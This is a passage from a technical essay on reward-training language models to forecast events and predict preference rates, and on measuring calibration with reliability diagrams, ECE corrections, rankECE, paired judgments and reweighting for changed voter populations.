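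They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, DPO, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. A second experiment added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table shows 95% intervals where the paper gives them:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 (0.187 to 0.211) | 0.067 (0.047 to 0.087) |
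| GRPO without the division, larger set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger set, seven responses combined | 0.190 (0.178 to 0.203) | 0.062 (0.041 to 0.082) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The best ReMax result was significantly better than both the original model (p < 0.001) and o1, a much larger model from 2024 (p < 0.05). Part of the improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 may come from combining seven responses rather than from the extra questions.

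Ordinary GRPO drifted toward extreme forecasts, as the theory predicts. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some responses contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they trained on the larger set, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

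In a simulation with a one-share bet on every test question, at the market price plus one cent, the ReMax model made $52 on a total cost of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. So the model's forecasts contained some information that the prices did not, even though the market had a much better Brier score.

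### AlphaBet and training on several dates

AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues trained, also has to find its own evidence. It searches a dated news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. The base model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The training set has 3,965 forecasting tasks, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events with three to ten forecast dates each. The reward is the negative Brier score plus penalties for formatting errors, and training omits GRPO's division. A response without usable probabilities scores −2, the lowest possible score.

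The test covers March to May 2026, with 797 forecasts on 230 events from a benchmark called Forecast-Dojo and 343 questions from another, FutureX. The Brier scores here add the squared errors over all outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the previous table:

| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy | Brier score, FutureX | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
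| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 (0.685 to 0.777) | 41.6% | 0.612 (0.561 to 0.664) | 51.3% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 (0.619 to 0.714) | 47.2% | 0.540 (0.494 to 0.590) | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 (0.574 to 0.677) | 50.5% | 0.528 (0.483 to 0.576) | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 (0.573 to 0.675) | 50.0% | 0.497 (0.444 to 0.552) | 58.9% |

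AlphaBet roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, but both trailed the human crowd. On average (geometric mean), AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about 67% of the probability that the crowd gave it, up from 48% before training. Other AI systems have come closer to good human forecasters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) cites one called AIA Forecaster that matched a benchmark set by superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

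Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates do not provide repeated judgments of the same example, because the available news differs on each date even though the outcome is the same.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to different models. With the same articles, AlphaBet's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the original model's. The articles AlphaBet found improved the scores of all four models tested, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. AlphaBet also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so part of the gain may just come from correcting a general bias in the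 original model's probabilities.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead generates questions from news articles, which gives far more training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, was trained on about 50,000 such questions and 2,000 from Metaculus. Since the model writes its own answers to open-ended questions, the reward combines the Brier term with a point for a correct answer, much as RLCR does. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and was more accurate than with the Brier score alone. For yes-or-no questions, the reward was just the Brier score.

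When Ye and colleagues applied a version of this method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's Brier score improved to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. The method trains on articles chosen in advance, and the trained model searched less than the original. The trained model also gives a confidence for only one answer, so on Forecast-Dojo the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes.

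### Many questions, fewer independent outcomes

One election can settle twenty questions about who wins which state and which policies follow. A forecaster who is wrong about the election will probably be wrong about many of them together. If N questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they give about as much information about the average error as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

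independent questions. With 1,000 questions in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 149.

Forecasts of the same event made on several dates are clearly not independent. Treating the 797 Forecast-Dojo forecasts as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.86, the square root of 797/230. Ye and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole events to calculate their intervals. Resampling events doesn't account for dependence between events with a common cause, such as two elections affected by the same recession.

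The intervals that Turtel and colleagues report assume that the questions are independent. If their 1,265 questions carried only as much information as half that number of independent ones, the advantage over o1 would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The improvement over the original model is much larger, so it is less likely to lose significance.

A model also learns less from questions whose outcomes are related. If it trains on twenty questions that all depend on one surprising result, it may learn that such surprises are common.

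### Leaked answers

A model can appear to forecast well because it has already seen the answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through the evidence in the prompt from leaks through the model's pretraining data. News archives cause leaks through the prompt when they misdate an article or show a later revision of it.

Turtel and colleagues placed every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. They also used another AI model, o3, to look for headlines that revealed later information, and removed the affected questions. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after GLM-4.5-Air was released, so the outcomes can't have been in its pretraining data.

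Training can leak answers too. If a model trains on a question about who won an election and then returns to an earlier question about the campaign, it has already been trained on the outcome. Turtel and colleagues report severe overfitting from repeated passes, so they trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order. The CRISPR experiment described earlier ran for 16 passes without such harm. The difference may be that news questions are easier to recognise and reveal more about each other's answers.

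Xu and colleagues note that accuracy often falls as test questions move further past a model's training period. Either leakage or outdated knowledge would produce this pattern. Only questions that are still open when the model answers them rule out leaked outcomes completely.

### Which questions resolve, and when

Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 31 December, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions have resolved yes and the other 85 are still open, so a dataset of only the resolved questions would make it look as if such events always happen. To avoid this bias, Turtel and colleagues limited their test set to questions whose original closing date had passed.

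Recalibration fitted on some platforms can also make calibration worse on another. Dai and colleagues fitted recalibration methods to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. They left out sports, weather, cryptocurrency and questions with little activity. For Qwen3-32B, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.111 to 0.040 on the original platforms but raised it from 0.097 to 0.141 on Kalshi. Platt scaling lowered it only to 0.079 on the original platforms and raised it to 0.148 on Kalshi. The fitted curves partly reflected how often questions on the original platforms resolve yes.

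Waiting for outcomes slows training and favours questions about the near future. Half of AlphaBet's training forecasts were made at most eight days before the event closed. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as they resolve, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Its developers trained a model for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Training on live questions prevents the model from seeing outcomes before it makes forecasts, but feedback on a question that takes a year to resolve still takes a year.

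Models can learn faster from market prices than from outcomes, but prices may be biased. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and the market price is 0.65, the price has a squared error of 0.0025 as an estimate of that probability, while the outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21. A model trained on the price would learn faster, but it would learn 0.65 instead of 0.7. Xu and colleagues warn that prices can also reflect herding and a shortage of traders.

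### Reasoning that fits the known outcome

Rewards can reinforce a bad argument that happened to predict one outcome correctly. Training on other outcomes normally corrects this, but if a model can recognise the event, it may learn to argue for the recorded result instead of weighing what people knew at the time.

There is still little evidence for this. Xu and colleagues describe it as a possible effect of rewarding single outcomes. They cite Singh and colleagues (2026), who reward the model for matching how often the answer is yes in similar cases and block part of the training signal. This method should reduce the role of luck, but it requires a good definition of "similar", and frequencies from small groups are noisy.

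The survey also cites a study of models' internal activations, which found that many forecasts are largely fixed before the model starts writing its reasoning. In such cases the written arguments probably don't explain the forecast, whether or not reward training caused this.

### Reward training or a simple recalibrator?

If reward training mostly corrects overconfidence, a method that needs far fewer resources could do the same. Xu and colleagues therefore propose comparing reward training with an external recalibrator, using the same model, data and compute.

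Dai and colleagues come closest to such a test. They compared two reward-trained forecasters with the Qwen3 models they started from. One is OpenForecaster. The other, Future-as-a-label, is a later model from Turtel's group, trained on 5,120 generated questions with the log score as the reward. Isotonic regression used 1,917 held-out questions:

| Model | Brier score | After isotonic regression | ECE | After isotonic regression | Brier score on Kalshi, no recalibration |
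|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.258 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.238 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.258 |

After both sets of models are recalibrated, the reward-trained models' Brier scores are better than the originals' by only 0.002 and 0.003. On these questions, fitting one curve to fewer than 2,000 outcomes produced most of the Brier score improvement that reward training did. On Kalshi, reward training helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one.

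The comparison favours the recalibrator, because its data came from the same platforms as the test questions, while the reward-trained models learned mostly from generated questions. OpenForecaster also trained with retrieved news articles but doesn't appear to have had them in this test.

Dai and colleagues' own method trains a 1-billion-parameter language model to take a question and another model's forecast and output a corrected probability. Correcting forecasts from Qwen3-8B gave a Brier score of 0.137, and correcting those from Qwen3-32B gave 0.133. Unlike isotonic regression, the method also improved calibration on Kalshi, lowering Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.059. The small model had a Brier score of 0.140 even without an initial forecast, which is a strong result for direct training, though the training data included human forecasts as well as outcomes.

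A matched experiment would give reward training and recalibration the same resolved questions and let the recalibrated model use the spare compute to average more responses. AlphaBet's results suggest that reward training would keep some advantage when the model has to search, since recalibration doesn't help the model find better articles.

### What carries over to preference rates

The GRPO results apply directly to votes because the reward calculation is the same for any yes-or-no outcome. As with forecasting, a developer who plans to train an AI judge on votes should first check how much the original model improves when its probabilities are recalibrated with a fitted curve, and should expect to refit the curve for votes from another website. Votes can also share a cause, for example when one person casts fifty of them, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling people rather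 than single votes.

Votes arrive within minutes and concern a fixed text, so delays and leaked news matter much less for them than for event forecasts. For the same reason, the benefit of training on several dates has no clear counterpart for votes. Polymarket's accuracy also does not show how well people could predict a preference rate, because traders can keep gathering evidence until an event is settled.

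Votes also let researchers compare a model with the actual split of opinion, which event data never show. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this on ChaosNLI for models that reason in words before giving a probability for each answer. One version rewarded the reasoning with a proper score, and another rewarded it according to a single sampled answer. Their average divergences from the human split were 0.065 and 0.063, and the difference was not consistent across the three training runs. The proper score appears to matter for training the probabilities, but perhaps not for training the reasoning before them.

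## Checking whether the probabilities are right

Testing a model requires judgments held out from training, recalibration and early stopping. One judgment per item is enough to test the model's calibration and compare it with other models, but measuring how far its reported probabilities are from each item's rate requires a second judgment on some items.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares the reports with the judgments. We sort the held-out items by report, divide them into bins such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot the fraction of 1s in each bin against the bin's mean report. The points lie close to the diagonal if the model is calibrated and form a flatter line if it is overconfident. For example, an overconfident model might report 0.9 where 75% of judgments are 1, and 0.1 where 25% are.

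How close the points should be depends on the number of judgments in each bin. For n judgments at a rate of q, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). At q = 0.7, a margin of 0.05 requires about 323 judgments in the bin, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 2,017. If 1,000 judgments are split equally among ten bins, the margin at q = 0.7 is about 0.09, so a fraction of 0.78 where the model reports 0.7 is no evidence of a fault. Even a perfectly calibrated model has about a 40% chance that at least one of ten points falls outside its 95% margin.

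### Why a perfect model has a positive ECE

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal. Chance moves points above and below the diagonal, and these distances don't cancel because ECE counts both as positive. In a bin of n judgments where a perfect model reports probability q, the expected distance is about 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/n). If the model's reports range evenly from 0 to 1, √(q(1 − q)) averages 0.39. With 1,000 items in ten bins, the expected ECE is then 0.8 × 0.39/√100, or about 0.03.

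| Held-out items | Equal-sized bins | Expected ECE of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |

An ECE of 0.03 may therefore mean nothing, and ECEs from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Bins can also hide errors. Suppose half the items in a bin have a report of 0.62 and a rate of 0.72, while the other half have a report of 0.68 and a rate of 0.58. The average report and the average rate are both 0.65, so the bin shows no gap, although every report is off by 0.1. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that binned ECE can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

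A simple way to allow for chance is to keep the model's reports, draw an artificial judgment for each item from its reported probability, and compute the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what ECE to expect if the reports are calibrated. For 1,000 evenly spread reports in ten bins, about 95% of the simulated values are below 0.045, so a measured ECE of 0.06 would be evidence of miscalibration, but 0.04 would not.

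### Estimates that correct the bias

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an estimate of the bias from the measured error. This is easiest with squared gaps. If a fraction f of the n judgments in a bin are 1, chance adds the variance of f to the expected squared gap, and f(1 − f)/(n − 1) estimates that variance. For example, in a bin of 100 items with a mean report of 0.70 and 74 judgments of 1, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0019, which leaves −0.0003. Negative values are normal because the estimates for a perfectly calibrated model average zero.

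Ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, has no such simple formula. The paper instead draws new fractions for each bin from a normal distribution around f, measures the average rise in ECE, and subtracts it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster integral. Neither correction accounts for errors that cancel within a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that narrower bins reduce this remaining bias. If the gap changes gradually with the report, doubling the number of bins cuts the bound on the bias to about a quarter.

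Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid bins altogether. They sort the items by report and compute

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − p_i)(Y_{i+1} − p_{i+1}),

where items i and i + 1 are neighbours in the sorted list. Neighbours have almost the same report, so their judgments are like two independent draws from the group of items with that report. If a fraction c of that group's judgments are 1, each bracket averages c − p, and the product averages (c − p)². Chance deviations have opposite signs as often as equal ones, so they cancel.

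On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of items and V is the total amount by which the gap c − p rises and falls over the scale. If the gap rises steadily from −0.1 to 0.1, V is 0.2, and with 1,000 items the shortfall is at most 0.0012.

Chatterjee and Barber tried the method on four models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. They compared the results with a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. Overall, rankECE was closer to this reference than binned estimates. Using one bin for every 20 reviews gave values that stayed too high, while a fixed ten bins worked well for only two of the four models.

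They also derive a formal test. Its statistic is rankECE times √n, divided by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)². For a calibrated model and a large sample, this exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. With 1,000 evenly spread reports, the test rejects calibration when rankECE is above 0.0095. Because it tests for any possible fault, it needs many more judgments than a test for one likely fault. If the model's reports are ten points too high, its squared error is 0.01, so by my calculation the test would detect the problem only about half the time. Comparing the mean report with the overall fraction of 1s would almost always detect it, because a gap of 0.1 is nearly eight standard errors.

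### Which calibration measures finite data can check

Without assumptions, nobody can reliably estimate the ECE of a model whose reports all differ, because the true frequency could jump between almost identical reports, as in Barber's jagged world. Chatterjee and Barber show a version of this for reports that cover an interval around 0.5. However large the sample, any estimator of the squared ECE is wrong by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution of the data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved that a procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every distribution only if its model mostly repeats a limited set of reports. A developer can arrange this by rounding every report to the nearest 0.05, both in testing and in use. A model that writes whole percentages already has at most 101 different reports.

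ECE can also jump when the reports barely change. Suppose everyone prefers B on 75% of items and A on the rest. A constant report of 0.75 has an ECE of zero. If the report changes to 0.749 on the items where everyone prefers B and 0.751 on the others, the ECE becomes 0.376. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a measure without such jumps. It is the average amount by which reports would have to change to make the model perfectly calibrated. For the changed reports in this example, it is at most 0.001.

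This distance is hard to estimate, so researchers often use the smooth calibration error instead. It is the largest possible average of weight × (Y − p), where each item's weight is between −1 and 1 and can change only gradually with the reported probability p. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), this error is the best available approximation to the distance, although the distance can be as large as roughly the square root of the error.

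*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) compares the sample sizes these measures need. Estimating the smooth error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² judgments. Estimating the calibration distance without overestimating it by more than ε takes on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 and 8,000 judgments. Avoiding underestimates of the distance as well takes a number of judgments that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of possible items.

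Decisions based on the reports can be wrong even when the distance is small. In the example, a person who chooses B whenever the report is at least 0.75 makes the wrong choice on every item. Rossellini and colleagues therefore propose the cutoff calibration error. For every interval of reports, they sum Y − p over the items in that interval and divide by the total number of items. The cutoff error is the largest absolute value of these results, here about 0.19. They proved that if a person acts whenever the report is above some threshold, first adjusting the reports with a function that never decreases would reduce their expected loss by at most twice the cutoff error.

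Single judgments are enough to estimate the cutoff error for any distribution. But the proven margin with n judgments is about 22/√n at 95% confidence, so a margin of 0.05 would take about 200,000 judgments. Simulating judgments from the reports, as for ECE, should give a much more practical threshold.

Stronger guarantees need more data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) considers people who may adjust the reports in any way, including reversing their order. To cover them, we have to raise the cutoff error to the power 2/3 or less, and halving the estimation error then takes eight times as many judgments, instead of four times as many. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows more generally that the number of judgments needed depends on the VC dimension of the set of adjustments people might make. With a few thousand judgments, I would use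 the diagram, a simulated threshold for ECE, and rankECE.

### Comparing scores with a constant and a rival

None of these measures would detect the forecaster who always states the overall average. We therefore next compare the model's Brier score or log loss with those of a rival model and a constant forecast equal to the fraction of 1s in the training data, using the same held-out judgments for all three. We compute the difference in score for each item, average the differences, and use their spread to calculate the standard error.

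If every item has a rate of 0.7, a model that reports 0.8 has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than one that reports 0.7. The difference on a single judgment has a standard deviation of 0.092. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, we need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.092/0.01)² ≈ 660

items. Detecting a five-point error takes four times as many, about 2,640. The log loss needs about 600 items for the ten-point error, so it has little advantage here. Comparing the mean report with the fraction of 1s takes only about 165, but it would miss a model that is ten points too high on half the items and ten points too low on the other half.

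A perfect model may beat the constant forecast only slightly. In the earlier example of lopsided and divisive questions, knowing every rate lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. Detecting that improvement takes about 130 judgments.

A model that does worse than the constant forecast may only need recalibration. With the log loss, a few items may also account for the result. If a model reports 0.999 and the judgment is 0, that one item adds 0.007 to the average loss over 1,000 items. That is a quarter of the increase from reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 on every item when the rate is 0.7.

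### Measuring item-level error with pairs

Since single judgments can't reveal item-level error, the last check needs a second judgment on a random subset of the test items. It must come from another randomly chosen member of the population who hasn't seen the first. Given the item, both judgments have an average of q and are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

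E[(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)] = (p − q)(p − q) = (p − q)².

The average of (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) over the subset therefore estimates the mean squared item-level error, even though nobody knows any item's rate. For a report of 0.7, the product is 0.09 if both judgments are 1, 0.49 if both are 0, and −0.21 if they differ. If the rate is 0.7, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42, so the average product is zero.

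The same pairs measure the noise. The square (Y₁ − Y₂)² is 1 when the judgments differ, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), so

E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²]/2 = q(1 − q).

For every pair, the two estimates add up exactly to the average of the two Brier scores. Here is the result for a model that always reports 0.5:

| | Every rate is 0.5 | Half the rates are 0, half are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
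| Noise, from (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared item-level error, from (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) | 0 | 0.25 |

When every rate is 0.5, each product is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 0.25/√400 = 0.0125, so the two cases are 20 standard errors apart.

Small errors are much harder to rule out, because the estimate is a squared error. If 400 pairs give an estimate of zero, the 95% interval extends to 0.0245, which still allows a typical error of 0.16. Showing that the typical error is below 0.05 would take about 38,000 pairs.

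More judgments per item help here, unlike in training, because we can average the product over every possible pair of an item's judgments. If every item's true rate is 0.5 and the model predicts it correctly, spending 800 judgments on 80 items with ten each, instead of 400 items with two each, reduces the standard error from 0.0125 to 0.0042. But 80 items may not include an unusual kind of question on which the model does badly.

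When a dataset has several votes per item, researchers often report the squared distance between p and the fraction f of votes for B, as Li and colleagues did with ten votes. Noise in f adds to this distance, so with five votes per item, even a perfect model scores 0.05 on average on items where voters overall are evenly split. With m votes per item, subtracting f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from each item's squared distance removes the noise on average, and the result equals the average over all pairs of votes.

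Together with rankECE, the pair estimate also shows what kind of error the model makes. If c is the average rate of the items that share a report, then

average of (p − q)² = average of (p − c)² + average of (q − c)².

The left-hand side comes from pairs on the same item. The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. Recalibration can remove it, and rankECE estimates it from neighbouring items. The second term, which *Experts Don't Cheat* calls the grouping loss, remains until the model distinguishes items that it now treats alike. The constant forecaster's error of 0.04 in the earlier example is all grouping loss, while the error of 0.16 for the forecaster who confuses the two kinds of question is all calibration error.

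Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting item-level information with fewer responses by asking people for a number instead of a yes or no. In place of 100 categorical labels per item, they used two or three ratings of how likely one sentence is to be true given another. Five models ranked in the same order with both kinds of data. But a person's estimate of a probability isn't the same as the share of people who choose a label, so ratings are safer for ranking models than for measuring how wrong their probabilities are.

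### The majority-label mistake

Researchers often test a model against the majority verdict, which makes an accurate model look underconfident. If 70% of people prefer B on every item, a model that reports 0.7 is exactly right. But with enough votes per item, the majority label is B every time, so the reliability diagram shows a frequency of 100% at a report of 0.7, an apparent error of 30 points. Raising the reports to 1 to remove this apparent error worsens the expected Brier score on individual votes from 0.21 to 0.30.

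The apparent calibration error against majority labels depends partly on how many people voted. If each voter has a 0.7 chance of choosing B, the majority label is B on 78% of items with three voters, 84% with five and 98% with 25.

Baan and colleagues used this problem to argue that researchers should stop measuring calibration this way when people disagree. Their oracle predicts the exact human split, so its top answer always matches the majority's and its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence falls below 100% when people disagree, and its ECE equals that gap. The oracle could reach an ECE of zero only by predicting something other than the human split.

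They propose comparing the reported probabilities with the human split on each item. For yes-or-no judgments, their main measure is the absolute distance |p − f|. On ChaosNLI, this comparison showed that temperature scaling reduced the number of very large errors but also the number of nearly perfect predictions. To see what a good result would look like, they built two artificial predictors, each from 20 randomly chosen votes per item. The KL divergence between the language model's error distribution and that of one such predictor was at least 150 times the divergence between the two predictors' error distributions, both before and after temperature scaling. The comparison somewhat favors the artificial predictors, because their 20 votes were among the 100 used for scoring.

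The absolute distance works only with many votes per item. With one vote, it is the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Five votes are still too few when the true rate of votes for B is 0.9. All five are for B 59% of the time, so reporting 1 gives an expected distance of 0.10, which is better than the 0.12 from correctly reporting 0.9. The squared distance doesn't reward exaggeration.

Tao and colleagues responded to the critique by keeping ECE and changing the labels. For each test item, they draw a label at random from the human votes, compute the ECE, and average the result over 100 such draws. An oracle is then calibrated, apart from the usual upward bias. They scored temperature scaling in this way after fitting it to three kinds of label:

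| Labels used to fit the temperature | ECE, CIFAR-10H | ECE, ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| One sampled vote per item | 1.53% | 2.82% |
| Full split of the votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |

A more flexible correction, which fitted a separate temperature for each item but still used majority labels, raised the ECE on ChaosNLI to 11.36%.

The most recent reply, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), studied Instagram comments, each rated by five annotators for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on the severity level for only 4.1% of comments in the main set. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label differed greatly in how well they matched the annotators' split. Recalibrating an existing model to that split gave most of the improvement that retraining did, on this dataset and on two others about abuse and irony.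 Testing against majority labels can also exclude the items on which people are most divided. Here it left out another 1,757 comments, 15.5% of those that counted as cyberbullying, because they had no single most common severity level.

I think the objection of Baan and colleagues rules out measuring calibration against majority labels, but not measuring calibration at all. A reliability diagram made from single held-out votes doesn't penalize the oracle, and it doesn't require a panel of annotators. Baan and colleagues are also right that calibration isn't enough, so it is worth paying for second judgments on part of the test set.

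### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises | The model is memorising votes | Stop earlier or regularise more |
| The reliability curve is flatter than the diagonal | Overconfidence, often from memorised votes | Fit a temperature on held-out votes |
| After reward training, most reports are near 0 or 1 but accuracy is unchanged | GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or a reward for matching the judgment | Remove the division, or use a proper score |
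| Every point lies above the diagonal, or every point below | The overall rate differs between the training and test votes | Check who voted and on what, then refit with Platt scaling |
| Reports of 0.7 go with a frequency near 100% | The test uses majority labels | Score against single votes |
| ECE changes a lot with the number of bins | Too few judgments per bin | Use rankECE or simulate a threshold |
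| ECE is low, but the Brier score is no better than the constant forecast's | The model can't tell the items apart, or the rates hardly vary | Buy pairs to find out which |
| The pair estimate is high and rankECE is near zero | Items with different rates get the same report | Improve the features or add more varied items |
| The pair estimate and rankECE are both high and about equal | The model separates the items but gives them the wrong probabilities | Recalibrate |
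| The pair estimate is near zero and the Brier score is near 0.25 | People are evenly divided on most items | Leave the model as it is |
| Paired judgments almost never differ, even on contested questions | The second judgment is a copy or comes from someone who saw the first | Collect the pairs again |

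## Groups, changed populations and use as a training reward

Suppose a chatbot's voters are programmers and students. Programmers cast two thirds of the votes, and 95% of them prefer answer B. Only 20% of the students do. The rate among voters is

2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70.

A model that reports 0.7 is right about these voters and passes every test in the previous section. It passes even the test with pairs, because both judges in a pair come from the same mixture. If more students then join until each group makes up half the users, the rate falls to 57.5% and the report is 12.5 points too high, although nobody has changed their mind. Held-out votes from the old population can't reveal this error, but about 120 votes from the new population on questions of this kind usually would.

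Even before the change, 0.7 described neither group. It was 25 points too low for programmers and 50 points too high for students.

### Recording, reweighting and conditioning

Every remedy starts with recording each judge's group. This takes no extra votes, but it has to happen at the time of voting, because a 0 or 1 alone doesn't identify the voter.

Reweighting multiplies each vote's loss by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the votes. Here programmers get a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and students get 1.5, and the best report becomes 0.575. Unequal weights reduce precision. If the votes are about equally noisy in both groups, the effective number of votes is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. For 50,000 votes this is about 44,400. If students had cast only 5% of the votes, it would be 9,500.

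Conditioning instead adds the judge's group to the model's input. The model then outputs 0.95 for programmers and 0.20 for students, and we can average these in any proportions without retraining. But each group needs enough votes of its own. Estimating the students' rate on one kind of question to within five percentage points takes about 246 student votes, or about 740 votes in all if students cast a third of them.

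Partial pooling reduces this problem by sharing data across groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) give each chatbot an overall score plus adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The adjustments stay near zero unless the votes support them, and the final ranking weights them by census shares. Because the adjustments are added together, the method would miss a preference found only among older Democrats, for example.

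People belong to many overlapping groups, and multicalibration requires the reports to be calibrated within every group on a list. If the groups don't overlap, a multicalibrated model stays calibrated however their shares of the population change. The model's input must identify the groups, though, because no single report can be calibrated for both programmers and students in the example.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many judgments this takes for a calibration error of ε:

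| Requirement | Judgments needed, up to constants and logarithms | For ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 400 |
| 5 groups, by estimating every combination separately | 2⁵/ε² | 12,800 |
| 20 groups, by estimating every combination separately | 2²⁰/ε² | 420 million |
| Many groups, by the best known method | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

The last figure grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, no method can improve on 1/ε³ by more than logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes eight times as many judgments instead of four. The original multicalibration algorithm from 2018 needed on the order of 1/ε⁷ judgments.

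This error measure weights each group by its size. If a group makes up 2% of the population and every report for it is off by 0.5, the group adds only 0.01 to the total error. Anyone who cares about a small group should test it separately.

### Judges who are not a random sample

A changed population breaks the random-judge assumption after training. Often it fails while the votes are coming in. Here are four ways, with the rate we want and the rate a model would learn:

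| How the votes arise | Target rate | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the users are programmers and half students, but programmers volunteer twice as often | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| On hard questions, 90% of specialists and 50% of other users prefer B. Specialists are 10% of users but judge all the hard questions | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 60% of people prefer B. Half of them vote, but only a quarter of those who prefer A do | 0.60 | 0.75 |
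| Half the questions are lopsided (q = 0.9) and half divisive (q = 0.5). People skip 80% of the divisive ones, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Reweighting by group fixes the first case if the programmers who volunteer think like those who don't. It can't fix the second, because no ordinary users judged the hard questions. Sending a random tenth of those questions to randomly chosen users would provide the missing votes.

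When people skip a question because of the answer they would have given, recording the skips at least lets us put limits on the true rate. In the third case, 30% of people vote for B, 10% vote for A and 60% skip, so the true rate for B could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. In the last case, the votes on each question are unbiased, so weighting each question according to how often people skip it restores the average of 0.70.

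Ties raise a similar problem. Petrova and colleagues found that participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those over 55 in 12.5%, so discarding ties removes a slightly larger share of the older participants' judgments. When asked which chatbot was more trustworthy, ethical and safe, participants declared a tie 65% of the time.

### Open voting and representative samples

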